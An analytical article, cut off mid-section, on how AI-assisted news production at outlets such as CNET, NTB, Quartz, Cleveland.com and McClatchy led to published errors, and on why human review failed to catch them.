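# AI-written news that went wrong, and what it shows about human oversight

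## How a news story is checked, and where AI enters

Generative AI is software that produces text or images on request. News outlets adopted it quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and journalists now use it to summarise documents, draft articles and rewrite copy. Outlets have published AI-assisted text containing factual errors, invented quotations or passages copied from other publications. In many of these cases, the outlet already required journalists to check the software's output.

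The Danish daily Politiken had such a rule in May 2025, when it ran a feature about an author with an AI-generated fact box (a short panel of background facts) beside it. The box was wrong about the author's prizes and books. Politiken has an AI tool that makes fact boxes from the paper's own archive, but someone had run a search in an open AI tool instead. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said the box had "not been fact-checked and verified afterwards, so our guidelines have been broken" (quoted in Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases at the trade publication Press Gazette).

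Politiken gave a slightly different account in the correction it attached to the online article. It linked the errors to tests of new tools based on the archive and said that human control "was not carried out properly". A reader who saw only the correction would conclude that the archive tool had failed and that somebody had checked its output badly. According to Kestler, the errors came from a different tool, and nobody checked its output.

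### The ordinary chain of checks

A two-person local paper works very differently from a weekly magazine, but most stories go through some version of the same checks. The reporter does the first one before filing, comparing the draft with the notes, recordings and documents behind it. Nobody else in the chain will normally see that material. The reporter still has to trust that the person interviewed was honest, or that the leaked memo is real, and the usual protection is a second source.

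An editor other than the writer then reads the story, a step known as the desk edit. The editor looks for gaps, unfairness, legal risk and figures that seem off, but usually has little besides the draft to go on. Unless something in the text prompts a question, the editor assumes that the interview took place, that the quotation matches the recording and that the reporter opened the long official report. This is reasonable, because reporters who invent things risk their careers, and an editor with a dozen stories to clear by evening can't report them all again.

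Some publications add a fact-checker, who goes back to the sources claim by claim. Fact-checkers take much less from the writer on trust, though they often start from the writer's own transcripts and contact list. The work is slow and expensive, so it is more common at magazines than at daily papers. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes an experimental AI system at the German news magazine Der Spiegel, which has fact-checkers, that is meant to take over routine parts of their job. Even publications with fact-checkers may not have them check every story. In 2025 the American magazine Wired withdrew an article that it judged to be an AI fabrication. Tobitt records that Wired then admitted that the piece had not been properly fact-checked and that no more senior editor had read it.

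Whoever publishes the story adds a headline and captions and assumes that the text underneath is finished. Anything added this late, such as a summary or a fact box, can miss the desk edit entirely. After publication, an error can only be corrected, which usually depends on a reader, or someone the story misquotes, noticing it and complaining. The outlet remains responsible throughout. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, Steigenberger explains that IPSO, a British press regulator, applies its code of practice, including the clause on accuracy, to all published content, whatever tools were used to make it.

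So the chain leans heavily on the writer. One person knows where each sentence came from, and the people downstream rely on that.

### Where AI enters

Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, studied how four large Norwegian newsrooms used AI during the 2025 parliamentary election. They interviewed nine managers and journalists, some of them twice, at the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet. The managers had planned chatbots for voters and live fact-checking of debates. Most of those plans failed in testing, and the newsrooms ended up using AI mainly as an everyday internal tool. At VG, journalists had to put any new idea to an AI service before discussing it with a colleague.

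One common use of AI was summarising sources. Each newsroom made a quiz that matched voters with parties, and the quiz makers at all but VG used AI to navigate the party programmes. Those at TV2 and Dagbladet also had it write summaries, which they rephrased by hand. The Dagbladet journalist had read most of the programmes but could not remember them word for word, and asked the AI tools where each party stood. AI was therefore used before the first check, when the writer compares the draft with its source. The writer may now be comparing the draft with an AI summary or answer instead. Any resulting mistake could have reached many people, since 918,000 completed TV2's quiz in an election with 3.2 million votes.

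AI also writes drafts. Dagbladet had what its AI manager called a "quotation story machine". A reporter entered an article from another outlet, such as the Daily Mail, and within seconds got back a draft to "fix … a bit, and post". The manager knew of people who had written three such stories in an evening while doing other work. Nobody at Dagbladet had reported the events in these stories, so there may be no notes or recordings to check the draft against, only the other outlet's article.

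AI can shift the meaning of a text it rewrites, even a finished article, though rewriting looks safer because the writer knows the original. NRK's staff used AI to translate and condense their own text, and VG's staff used it to simplify language for young readers. The financial news agency Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025. By late March, The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had to remove after publication.

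Finally, software can publish without anyone reading the text first. *Guide for brug af kunstig intelligens på Altingets og Mandag Morgens redaktioner* (2023), the AI rules of two Danish political outlets, allows this for graphics and short factual articles built from data on bills, population or election results. With reliable data and a narrow format, the outlets in effect check the source and the procedure in advance instead of checking each article.

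### Why the errors are hard to see

A hallucination is fluent AI output that is false or unsupported by its stated source. Hallucinations happen because a language model builds text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on the request and the patterns in the text it learned from. This process is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false, so a false sentence can be as fluent and specific as a true one. In a collection of definitions by Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, the risk analyst Avivah Litan says chatbots present fabricated names, dates and events "with confidence and authority".

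AI undermines the desk edit in particular. Editors learn to look for signs of trouble such as a misspelt name, a missing attribution or two paragraphs that don't quite join. In a human reporter's copy, these often go together with careless reporting, so a clean draft is weak evidence of careful work. AI produces clean copy whether or not the work behind it was careful.

A case at the Norwegian news agency NTB shows how hard fabrications can be for an editor to spot. In October 2025, the agency published a story about the annual security report of Telenor, a telecoms company. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, the story reportedly contained five fabricated quotations and a "security director" who did not exist. An editor would expect a story about a company's security report to quote someone with roughly that title, so nothing about the form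 of the text was odd. Telenor knew its own staff and alerted the agency, which withdrew the story the same morning.

### What the guidelines ask for

The standard safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must check or approve AI output before it takes effect. The Swedish tabloid Aftonbladet, for example, requires a human to review everything it publishes.

*Guiding the Way* (de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds, 2024) examined 37 of 41 published AI guidelines, from 17 countries, using topic-sorting software and close reading. The need for humans in the media process recurred throughout the set. The Dutch news agency ANP describes its method as "human-machine-human", with a person at the start and end of every chain of decisions. The Canadian broadcaster CBC promises that no journalism will go out "without direct human involvement and oversight".

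*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) found that every news outlet it covered required human oversight for all or most uses of AI, but the outlets disagreed about what AI may do. It lists ANP and Der Spiegel as allowing AI to create articles under supervision, while the Financial Times, Le Parisien and Süddeutsche Zeitung say that only humans write theirs. A comparison of 52 news organisations, summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Uncovering similarities in news organisations' AI guidelines*, also found broadly similar policies. Interviewees in Dutch newsrooms told *On Controlled Change* (2025) that one of the most important elements of their guidelines was that AI should complement people and not replace them.

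A finding about nearly all guidelines can't be assumed to hold for nearly all newsrooms. The 37 documents were all public, 32 came from Europe and North America, and a few belonged to organizations that are not newsrooms, such as the software company Adobe and the British regulator Ofcom. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* cites a survey from late 2024 in which about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South said their newsroom had no AI policy.

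The requirement also has exceptions. The German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, which is in the 17-country sample, still requires editorial checks but replaces the check of each item with a plausibility check of the data behind it. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows some AI content, such as chatbot responses, to appear without prior human review.

The larger weakness is that the guidelines are often vague. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues note that many of them lack detail on how to put their principles into practice, and that they may not match what newsrooms do. For example, a rule that a person must review AI text doesn't specify what the reviewer should compare the text with or how long the review should take.

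### How a reviewer goes wrong

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, lists it among the ways editorial judgment passes to language models without anyone deciding that it should.

It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output. The NTB story is a likely example, if whoever handled it believed the quotations were real. This is an inference, since the public description mentions only improper use of AI. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no sign of it. The Dagbladet quiz maker risked this second kind of error. He put his questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts where their answers were inconsistent. That will catch many mistakes, but if both systems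 make the same mistake, nothing prompts him to check.

Automation complacency is when people check a machine less closely because it usually seems to work. TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern, who found her two AI tools fairly reliable. She told Reisjå and Løvlie that she asked follow-up questions whenever an answer looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right. Four or five errors got into the quiz. She also said she would have done the work by hand with enough time, so haste is at least as good an explanation as misplaced confidence, though the two are hard to separate in practice.

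Rubber-stamp review is approval by someone who did not, or could not, examine the material. In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Ventures Media, which publishes Elle in Belgium, about articles published under the names of journalists who did not seem to exist. An executive answered that the articles came entirely from AI as part of a test and "have not been editorially reviewed". The articles now carry a notice, quoted by Tobitt, saying that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. That notice is false unless staff went back and reviewed the articles before adding it.

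### Three failures under one word

After an incident, outlets tend to say that oversight failed. This can mean that there was no check, that the check could not have caught the error, or that it could have but did not.

If Kestler's account is right, Politiken's fact box belongs with the cases where a check was missing. The rule existed, but nobody applied it. The quality of human reviewers doesn't matter in a case like this, because nobody reviewed the box.

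Whether a check can find an error depends on what the checker knows and has access to. In the TV2 quiz, one AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which favoured one side because opponents of Norway's wealth tax use it as an argument. The intern knew little about economic policy, so she could have reread the question many times without noticing the problem. An economics journalist spotted it when the quiz was circulated for comments, and the phrase was removed. A desk editor who sees an invented quotation, but not the interview it supposedly comes from, would also struggle to detect the error.

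Her four or five other errors look at least partly different. She attributed them to not having checked properly, or to a matter of definition. The party programmes were available, and one of her tools gave clear references to them, so checking against them would probably have exposed any factual errors. Checking would probably also have exposed the errors at the technology site CNET, where editors revised 77 AI drafts before publication and, by Tobitt's count, 41 were later corrected. At NRK, the most experienced quiz maker in the Norwegian study did catch his tool's errors, but he concluded that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself and stopped using it.

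Each failure needs a different fix. A newsroom that skips checks can set its publishing system to block any text that nobody has signed off. This does not help an editor who has the draft but not the recording, and giving editors the recordings will not help much if they have no time to listen to them.

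## When editors approve a machine's draft

The American technology site CNET ran a trial of AI-written articles in the winter of 2022–23. An editor worked on every article before publication, and CNET still had to correct more than half of them. The software is long out of date, but the editor's job has changed much less. Editors still receive a finished draft and have to decide whether to publish it.

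### How CNET made the articles

In November 2022 CNET Money, the site's personal-finance team, began testing an in-house AI engine on short explainers such as "What Is Compound Interest?". CNET said it wanted to find out whether the software could help its busy staff cover such topics. The Desk's *CNET editor unapologetic over use of error-prone robot* connects the explainers with affiliate links, which earn a publisher commission when readers buy through them. CNET's owner, the marketing and media company Red Ventures, also stood to gain from any traffic the pages drew from Google searches.

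An editor first generated an outline, the engine produced a draft, and the editor then expanded and edited it. CNET counted 77 such stories, about 1% of what it published over the same period. Editors also had a plagiarism checker to run, so the risk that the engine might copy had evidently been foreseen.

The articles appeared under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to hover over the byline to see a disclosure that "automation technology" had generated the text, along with a claim that it had been "thoroughly edited and fact-checked by an editor on our editorial staff". According to The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half*, even CNET writers outside the small team that ran the tool had difficulty telling its articles from human ones.

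Gael Breton, an online marketer, seems to have been the first outsider to notice, and tweeted about it in January 2023. The technology news site Futurism then reported the story. Commenting on that report, Pixel Envy's *Titles Owned by Red Ventures Are Publishing Articles Generated by AI* noted that Red Ventures was doing the same at two of its other sites, Bankrate and CreditCards.com, and that CreditCards.com disclosed it more clearly.

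CNET responded by dropping "Staff" from the byline. On 16 January its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, defended the trial in a post to readers. She assured them that an editor "with topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story before it was published. The articles she pointed to included the explainer on compound interest.

### The compound-interest article

Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) found three mistakes in that explainer. The best known concerns a $10,000 deposit earning 3% interest, compounded once a year. CNET wrote that "you'll earn $10,300 at the end of the first year".

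The usual formula for compound interest is

balance = P × (1 + r/n)^(n × t)

where P is the deposit, r the yearly rate, n the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t the number of years. Here P is 10,000, r is 0.03, and n and t are both 1, so the balance is 10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. The saver's earnings are the balance minus the deposit, or $300. The published sentence overstated them more than thirtyfold.

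The sentence reads smoothly because every number in it is right. The account does hold $10,300 after a year. The mistake is the word "earn", which doesn't stand out because the same sentence has just described an account that "earns 3% interest". CNET's article introduced the formula as the way "to calculate compound interest", but the formula gives the balance, and neither the engine nor the editor subtracted the deposit. An editor who redid the sum on a calculator would have got $10,300, seen that it matched the draft, and quite possibly moved on.

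The article's next example had the same fault. CNET later corrected the earnings to $304.53, which is what $10,000 earns in a year at 3% interest compounded daily, so the original figure was presumably $10,304.53. An editor who compared the two examples would have found them consistent with each other.

The formula may have had another problem, which neither Futurism's list of errors nor CNET's correction mentions. As Futurism quoted it, the formula divides the interest rate by the "number of compounding periods", while the exponent uses the "number of compoundings per period". Both should be the number of times interest compounds per year. Someone who took the first phrase literally for a two-year deposit of $10,000 at 3%, compounded annually, would divide the rate by two and get $10,302.25 instead of $10,609. The mistake would not show up in the worked example, because all of these quantities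 equal one for a one-year deposit with annual compounding.

The second mistake was about car loans. On a loan of $25,000 at 4%, the article stated, "you'll pay a flat $1,000 in interest per year". Again the arithmetic is right, since 4% of $25,000 is $1,000, but borrowers owe interest only on what they have yet to repay, which shrinks every month. Over five years, the term given in CNET's correction, the payment is about $460 a month. The interest is roughly $916 in the first year and $118 in the last, for a total of $2,625, compared with $5,000 at a flat $1,000 a year.

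The third error was a false claim about what banks sell, which a calculator would not have caught. The article said that a one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product that locks money away for a fixed time, compounds only once, at the end. Futurism disproved this by finding a one-year certificate from Chase that compounds daily and another from Capital One that compounds monthly.

After Futurism asked about these errors, CNET's staff rechecked the article and found another. It had confused APR, here the yearly rate before compounding, with APY, which includes compounding. The abbreviations differ by one letter, and most readers would not notice the mix-up. Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* reprints the full correction and dates it to less than an hour after Guglielmo's post went live. CNET then put a notice on almost all the AI articles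 that it was reviewing them for accuracy.

The mistakes mattered more because, as Futurism pointed out, people who look up what compound interest is are the least likely to notice that $10,300 can't be right.

### The audit and the pause

Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that CNET Money audited all 77 stories and corrected 41. CNET said that only a "small number" needed substantial correction. The others had less serious faults than the compound-interest piece, including incomplete company names, transposed numbers and wording that senior editors found vague. CNET gave no separate totals for factual errors, vagueness and copying, so the share of articles that would have misled a reader is unknown.

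The distinction matters for judging the editors because some of these faults are easier to spot than others. Vague wording is visible in the draft, and catching it is part of ordinary editing. A transposed number may look normal until somebody compares it with its source. Copied phrases are even harder to spot, since a sentence taken from a competent competitor is likely to be clear and accurate.

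In some of the corrections, CNET said it had "replaced phrases that were not entirely original". Futurism had already shown that an article on overdraft fees used nearly the same phrasing as an earlier one from Forbes Advisor. The Daily Beast reported Futurism's finding that the engine's articles used other outlets' text with some words replaced by synonyms. A checker that looks only for exact matches would miss this. CNET said that in a handful of stories, either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the resemblance. It did not say how many stories involved each of these quite different failures.

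Guglielmo told staff about the pause on a call days before CNET published these findings. She insisted that the company had used the software "quietly" and not "in secret". Lindsey Turrentine, the executive in charge of content, predicted that "this will pass". The Desk reported that Turrentine declined to answer employees worried about wrong data and possible plagiarism.

It is still disputed how long CNET had been using AI. The Desk cites reports that CNET and Red Ventures had used such software for well over a year, which doesn't fit a test that began in November. Guglielmo complained on the call that writers had confused the engine with a tool that inserts numbers into stories about interest rates or stock prices. If the older software was that kind of tool, both accounts could be true. The tool can fail in only a few predictable ways because it puts the day's rate into a fixed sentence,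 while the engine explains what the rate means and could make a mistake in any sentence.

Afterwards, CNET moved the disclosure out from behind the byline and named each article's editor alongside "CNET Money". It also began work on automatic citations and links for data points and direct quotations. The citations were probably the most useful change, because they give an editor something to compare the draft with.

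Red Ventures' plans were more mixed. According to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*, the reworked system would have better plagiarism checks and give every AI text an "AI likeness" score. Cameron Hurta, who edited AI-powered content for the company, told staff the scores would help ensure that the text "still reads human-like" and that nobody would tag it as AI. Such a score doesn't measure accuracy, so it wouldn't catch an error like confusing $300 in savings earnings with $10,300. If it worked, it would remove some of the few surface signs that might make an editor check a draft more closely.

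CNET published an AI policy in June 2023. The version in place by August 2024 ruled out stories "completely written by an AI" and the use of AI for hands-on product testing. It still allowed AI to generate portions of an article, which editors would then edit and fact-check. The hover text on the original 77 articles had also promised readers editing and fact-checking.

### The Daily Beast's short summaries

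Nearly four years later, The Daily Beast, the American news site that had reported on CNET's troubles, had a similar experience with much shorter texts. It tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes how an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails.

The Daily Beast's standing rules require its journalists and editors to take part "at every step from conception to completion and publication" whenever it uses outside AI tools in its journalism. A journalist must request the AI after judging that it will make the work better and faster, and the site must disclose its use. The rule on human oversight does not specify what journalists and editors should compare the text with.

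To check a summary, an editor has to compare it with the full story. Summaries should be among the easiest things to check, because they are short and everything in them should be in the story. At 250 words a minute, an editor can read a 150-word summary in 36 seconds. If the story is 900 words long, reading both takes seven times as long, even before the editor goes back and forth between them.

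To check the cheat properly, an editor has to read the story, just as someone writing it by hand would, so the AI saves only the few minutes it takes to compose 150 words. The NRK quiz maker who gave up his AI tool had run into the same problem. An editor under pressure to show that the tool saves time has a reason to read only the cheat.

### Careless editors, or a task that hides errors?

Engadget blamed CNET's editors for the copying, because it was their job to make sure that the engine's text was original. There is a reasonable case for blaming them for the factual errors too. Vice thought the mistakes were so basic that a distracted teenager could have caught them. Staff found the confusion between APR and APY soon after Futurism got in touch, so the team had the knowledge it needed. Outsiders were already looking for mistakes when Guglielmo held up the compound-interest article as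 an example, so that would have been a good time for somebody to reread it.

The workload doesn't obviously excuse the editors either. The 77 articles between November and mid-January work out to about seven a week for the whole team. Futurism suggested that a deluge of AI explainers might make editors lose focus, as safety drivers in self-driving cars tend to do when they only have to watch. Seven a week is hardly a deluge, though it would matter how much time each editor had and what other work they were doing.

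Still, carelessness is a poor explanation for a correction rate above 50%. One careless editor would approve a few bad articles. When most articles need correcting, the process is the more likely cause, unless the whole team was careless. In that case, managers would need to explain why their safeguard depended on everyone being careful.

A desk editor normally relies on the writer's own check, but CNET's engine had no notes, and no reporter checked its draft before the editor saw it. The editor therefore had to do the writer's check as well as the desk edit, on text that looked as though somebody had already checked it. Editors had also generated the outline and added passages of their own, so they were partly proofreading their own work, which people do badly.

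Editing a draft and verifying its claims are separate tasks, although CNET did not distinguish between them in its promise to readers. An editor works mostly from the text itself, checking whether the explanation is clear, whether anything is missing, and whether paragraphs contradict each other. Verification means checking each claim against sources outside the text to find out whether it is true.

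The compound-interest article would have passed a decent edit because it was clear, covered the topic, and used examples that agreed with each other. To verify it, an editor would have had to check what the $10,300 consisted of, put the car loan into a repayment calculator, and look up the terms of a few real certificates of deposit. These checks are easy and take only a few minutes, but an editor who only reread the article would not have made them.

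Editing can even get in the way of fact-checking. An editor who has tightened a sentence could easily feel that they have dealt with it, when they looked only at the wording and the claim may be as wrong as before.

People can still notice errors in a finished draft, especially if they expect them. In the same week as CNET's correction, a BuzzFeed News reporter had ChatGPT write a story about the CNET affair. By Futurism's account, she had to rewrite her prompt several times before it stopped inserting factual errors. She noticed them, but she knew the subject and was writing about AI errors at the time. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that journalists at the newspaper chain McClatchy are told the company's AI tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". An editor who believed that would see little reason to verify a draft.

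The design of the task looks like the larger cause at CNET, though carelessness also played a part, certainly where an editor failed to run the plagiarism checker properly. CNET could have tested this, because it knew which editor had handled each article. If two or three people had edited most of the 41 corrected articles, that would suggest they were at fault. It would be hard to blame individuals if the corrections were spread evenly across the team.

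### "Humans make mistakes, too"

When Vice and Futurism asked about the compound-interest article, a CNET spokesperson replied that the site was looking for other inaccuracies that might have "made it through the editing process, as humans make mistakes, too". The humans here are the editors, and Vice took the reply as shifting blame onto the one responsible. Editors do miss things, but the defence is self-defeating because the editor was the safeguard CNET had promised its readers.

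The other form came in the January note, under the heading "AI engines, like humans, make mistakes". It compares the engine with a human writer, which makes it a better argument, because human-written news also contains plenty of errors and nobody concludes that people should stop writing it. If AI drafts, once edited, were no worse than what CNET's freelancers and staff produced, the only remaining complaint against the trial would be about disclosure.

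The figure of 41 out of 77 can't show whether the engine made more errors than human writers, because there is no fair comparison. CNET checked every AI article for errors, while an ordinary article usually gets a correction only if somebody complains. An equally thorough audit of human-written explainers would find errors that no reader had reported, some as minor as an incomplete company name. Comparing 53% with the site's normal correction rate would therefore make the engine look worse than it was. The comparison could also err in the engine's favor if auditors, under public pressure to finish quickly, missed some errors.

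A fair test would give the same editors explainers on the same topics, some drafted by people and some by the engine. Auditors who did not know which were which would then check every claim and count serious errors, trivial errors, vague wording and copied phrases separately. The test would need more articles than CNET's 77, because with 77 in each group and error rates around one half, a gap of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be chance.

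The same test could help decide between the two explanations for the editors' failure. Editors would give half of the drafts of each kind a normal edit, and for the other half they would list the claims and find a source for each. If the normal edit left far more errors in the engine's drafts than in the human ones, and the claim-by-claim check reduced both to the same low level, then the editors were competent but had been given the wrong task. If serious errors survived the claim-by-claim check too, the editors themselves would be the problem.

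Somebody would also have to record how long each method takes. CNET argued that the engine would free writers and editors for testing, research and reporting. If drafting an explainer by machine and then verifying every claim takes as long as having a person write it, and the error rates are equal, CNET would have no reason to use the engine.

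## How much one person can check

Together, CNET's editors handled about seven AI-drafted articles a week. In October 2026, one writer at the business news site Quartz was publishing more than 50 AI-assisted articles a day. At that pace, a reviewer has more errors to find and less time to look for each one.

### The arithmetic

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get through:

faulty stories published per day = drafts × share with an error × (1 − catch rate)

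The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer stops or corrects before publication. Suppose a newsroom produces 50 drafts a day and ten of them contain an error. If the reviewer catches 90% of the faulty drafts, the newsroom publishes one faulty story a day, compared with five if the reviewer catches 50%.

If a reviewer catches the same share of errors, doubling the drafts doubles the number of errors published. But that share will probably fall as the same person reviews more. Someone who handles fifty stories in an eight-hour day has 9.6 minutes for each, compared with 48 minutes for ten stories, and that time has to cover everything from choosing the subject to adding the headline.

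Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faulty drafts when checking ten drafts a day, but only 50% when checking 50. If 20% of drafts are faulty, published errors rise from one per five-day week to five per day, a 25-fold increase for five times the output. To get back to one error a week while checking 50 drafts a day, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of the faulty drafts, with a fifth of the time for each.

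A publisher's software may make far fewer mistakes than this, which would help a lot. If only 2% of drafts were faulty, a reviewer who caught half of the faulty ones would let through one every two days. But the publisher would have to measure both the share of drafts that are faulty and the share of those the reviewer catches, and a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may become complacent. The formula also counts every faulty story equally, whether it gets a weekday wrong or garbles an allegation of sexual assault.

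### Quartz

Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one writer's byline on 8 October. They included pieces on stock prices, cybersecurity, AI drug research and the best dog breeds for children. Waugh puts the writer's output at around 20,000 words a day, most of it rewritten from other sources.

At 250 words a minute, one person could read all 20,000 words in 80 minutes. But to check a rewrite, the writer also has to read the original. If the originals were twice as long, reading everything once would take four hours, leaving about four and a half minutes per story for all the other work. The stories also cover a range of subjects, and few people know enough about both drug research and the stock market to notice a plausible mistake in either.

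We can only infer how much of the text AI wrote. *Quartz after the obituary* (Hobson, 2026) reports results from an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It rated two of the articles as entirely AI-generated and a third article as mostly AI-generated. Hobson cautions that such tools can't prove how much AI wrote and that volume alone reveals little about accuracy. A good model rewriting a sound article may introduce few errors, and other staff may share the checking.

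Waugh infers that the business case rests on newsletters. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025, when the site claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers. Traffic from Google and social media has plunged, so articles on the open web now earn less. The newsletters still appear to carry original journalism, and Quartz has launched a six-part investigative podcast. Hobson thinks cheap web articles could help pay for such work, but could also damage the reputation that makes people want it.

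AI-assisted writing can be slower than this. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* mentions an editor at the magazine Fortune who produced more than 600 articles with AI in eight months. That works out to three or four per working day, which leaves over two hours for each.

### Cleveland.com

At Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's Plain Dealer, reporters still gather the news, and AI writes up some of it. In January 2026 the paper started an AI "rewrite desk", named after the journalists who used to take reporters' notes over the phone and turn them into stories. According to the Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026), a reporter sends notes and quotations to a rewrite editor, who has the AI draft a story. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check.

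This is a better design than CNET's because one of the reviewers knows where the material came from. A second check can also catch much of what the first misses. If each independently catches 70% of faulty drafts, only 9% get past both, compared with 30% for a single check. The gain shrinks if either the editor or the reporter reads less closely because the other is also checking.

Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, said that the AI hallucinates and is most likely to get quotations wrong. She told Columbia Journalism Review that no error had reached publication (*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News*, 2026). The desk was only weeks old at the time, and she could only know about errors that someone had noticed.

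The editor, Chris Quinn, argues that the desk frees an extra day a week for each reporter. Atassi gives the example of Hannah Drown, who used the time to sit at kitchen tables with farmers worried about a land deal. The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and it closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago. Without an AI draft, a suburban council meeting may realistically get no story. Poynter quotes Quinn making a similar point about the site's AI-generated videos: "We're using AI because we don't have resources to do it any other way."

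It is less clear that reporters keep the time they save. Atassi said that reporters were producing the same number of stories as before. Quinn told The Washington Post that reporters in three suburban counties now had to file four a day with AI's help. Both statements could be true if the quota applies to only a few people. In an eight-hour day, a reporter filing four stories has two hours for each, but all the drafts go to the rewrite desk. With one reporter per county, a single rewrite editor would get 12 drafts a day and have 40 minutes for each, or 20 minutes with two reporters per county. An earlier set of AI tools had already turned up so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

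Some staff doubt that the checks work as described. One told the Post anonymously that AI stories go out with minimal guardrails. Another had been marked down in a performance review for using AI too little. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft.

In September 2026 the site published a story by its "Express Desk", which uses AI, under the name of the government reporter Kaitlin Durbin, who was on her honeymoon. "I did not write or review a word of it," she wrote, in a post quoted by Tobitt. The site removed her name and added a note saying the byline had been "added to the story in error". Durbin objected to the use of her name, and the story itself may have been accurate. But a reader who saw the byline would have assumed that she vouched for the facts. The site did not say in the note who, if anyone, had done the checking a reporter would normally do.

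### McClatchy

McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, uses a "content scaling agent" to make more stories out of reporting it has already published. The tool runs on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'*, a journalist enters links to one or more articles, picks up to five target audiences and sets a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool can also produce a bulleted summary, a video script and an explainer optimised for Google. Someone who made a version of one story for each of five audiences and used all the other options would produce eight new pieces that need checking.

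Eric Nelson, then the vice president of local news, made the company's case to staff in March 2026: "We need more stories and we need more inventory." He said the tool finds new angles and audiences, and that some of its versions had done better than the originals. Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, called it "faster and more accurate than doing it manually". A company negotiator told the union at the Sacramento Bee, one of the company's papers, that the tool would give journalists more time for original reporting.

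McClatchy's finances explain some of the urgency. In November, executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). Paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*).

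Reporters can miss errors when they check the extra stories. In April 2026 the Bee used the tool for a story about women who had accused Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned, of sexual assault. CJR found that one sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the error.

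These reporters had done the reporting themselves, so they were about as well placed as any reviewer could be to catch the mistake. Its details came from the women's real accounts, so the tool didn't need to invent anything. CJR suggests that the reporters missed it because the tool had added a layer of work, checking machine copy for errors they would never have made themselves. Familiarity may also have contributed, since people who know what a sentence should say can easily read it that way.

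McClatchy removed the line without a correction. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said that the reviewers had "confirmed it was factual" and that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. Even by his account, the reviewers approved a sentence that left readers unsure which witness had made a statement about a sexual assault. The Bee's AI-assisted evening roundups have also mixed up days of the week. Those errors are much less serious, but the formula counts them the same.

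In its AI policy, The Bee requires human editing of every story but also assures readers that its automated content does not use technology that can make up facts. That may be true of older software that fills in story templates, but it is not true of a language model. A reviewer who believed the assurance would look for typing errors when the danger is false statements.

In March, 31 of the 35 members of the Bee's union wrote to management to withhold their bylines from the tool's stories. Some of their objections concern trust. Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, reports on traffic deaths and does not want to tell bereaved families that a chatbot may rework their story. CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) also quotes her as saying that editors will be "even more swamped than they are now", which she said will hurt the stories that reporters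 care about most. If she is right, counting errors in the AI stories will understate the damage, because editors who spend time on machine-made summaries will have less time for investigations and will catch a smaller share of the errors in human-written copy too.

In September 2026 McClatchy laid off journalists across the chain. The Idaho Statesman, which had recently begun using the tool, lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Before the cuts it had one editor for every four or five reporters. The remaining editor now has eight reporters, plus any AI copy to check.

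The remaining staff also have reasons not to review drafts too strictly. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reports that McClatchy executives warned reluctant journalists to embrace AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer at the Statesman, told Columbia Journalism Review for *Fighting the Machine* (2026) that reporters worry about falling behind in page views, which managers track, if they refuse to put their names on AI stories. Reporters under these pressures may hesitate to hold up a draft over a doubtful sentence.

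### Four Norwegian newsrooms

Most of this evidence comes from complaints and company statements. Reisjå and Løvlie studied the work itself more closely in four Norwegian newsrooms. They conducted 13 interviews between January and November 2025, speaking to each newsroom's AI manager before and after the election campaign, and once to each of the five journalists who worked on the voter quizzes.

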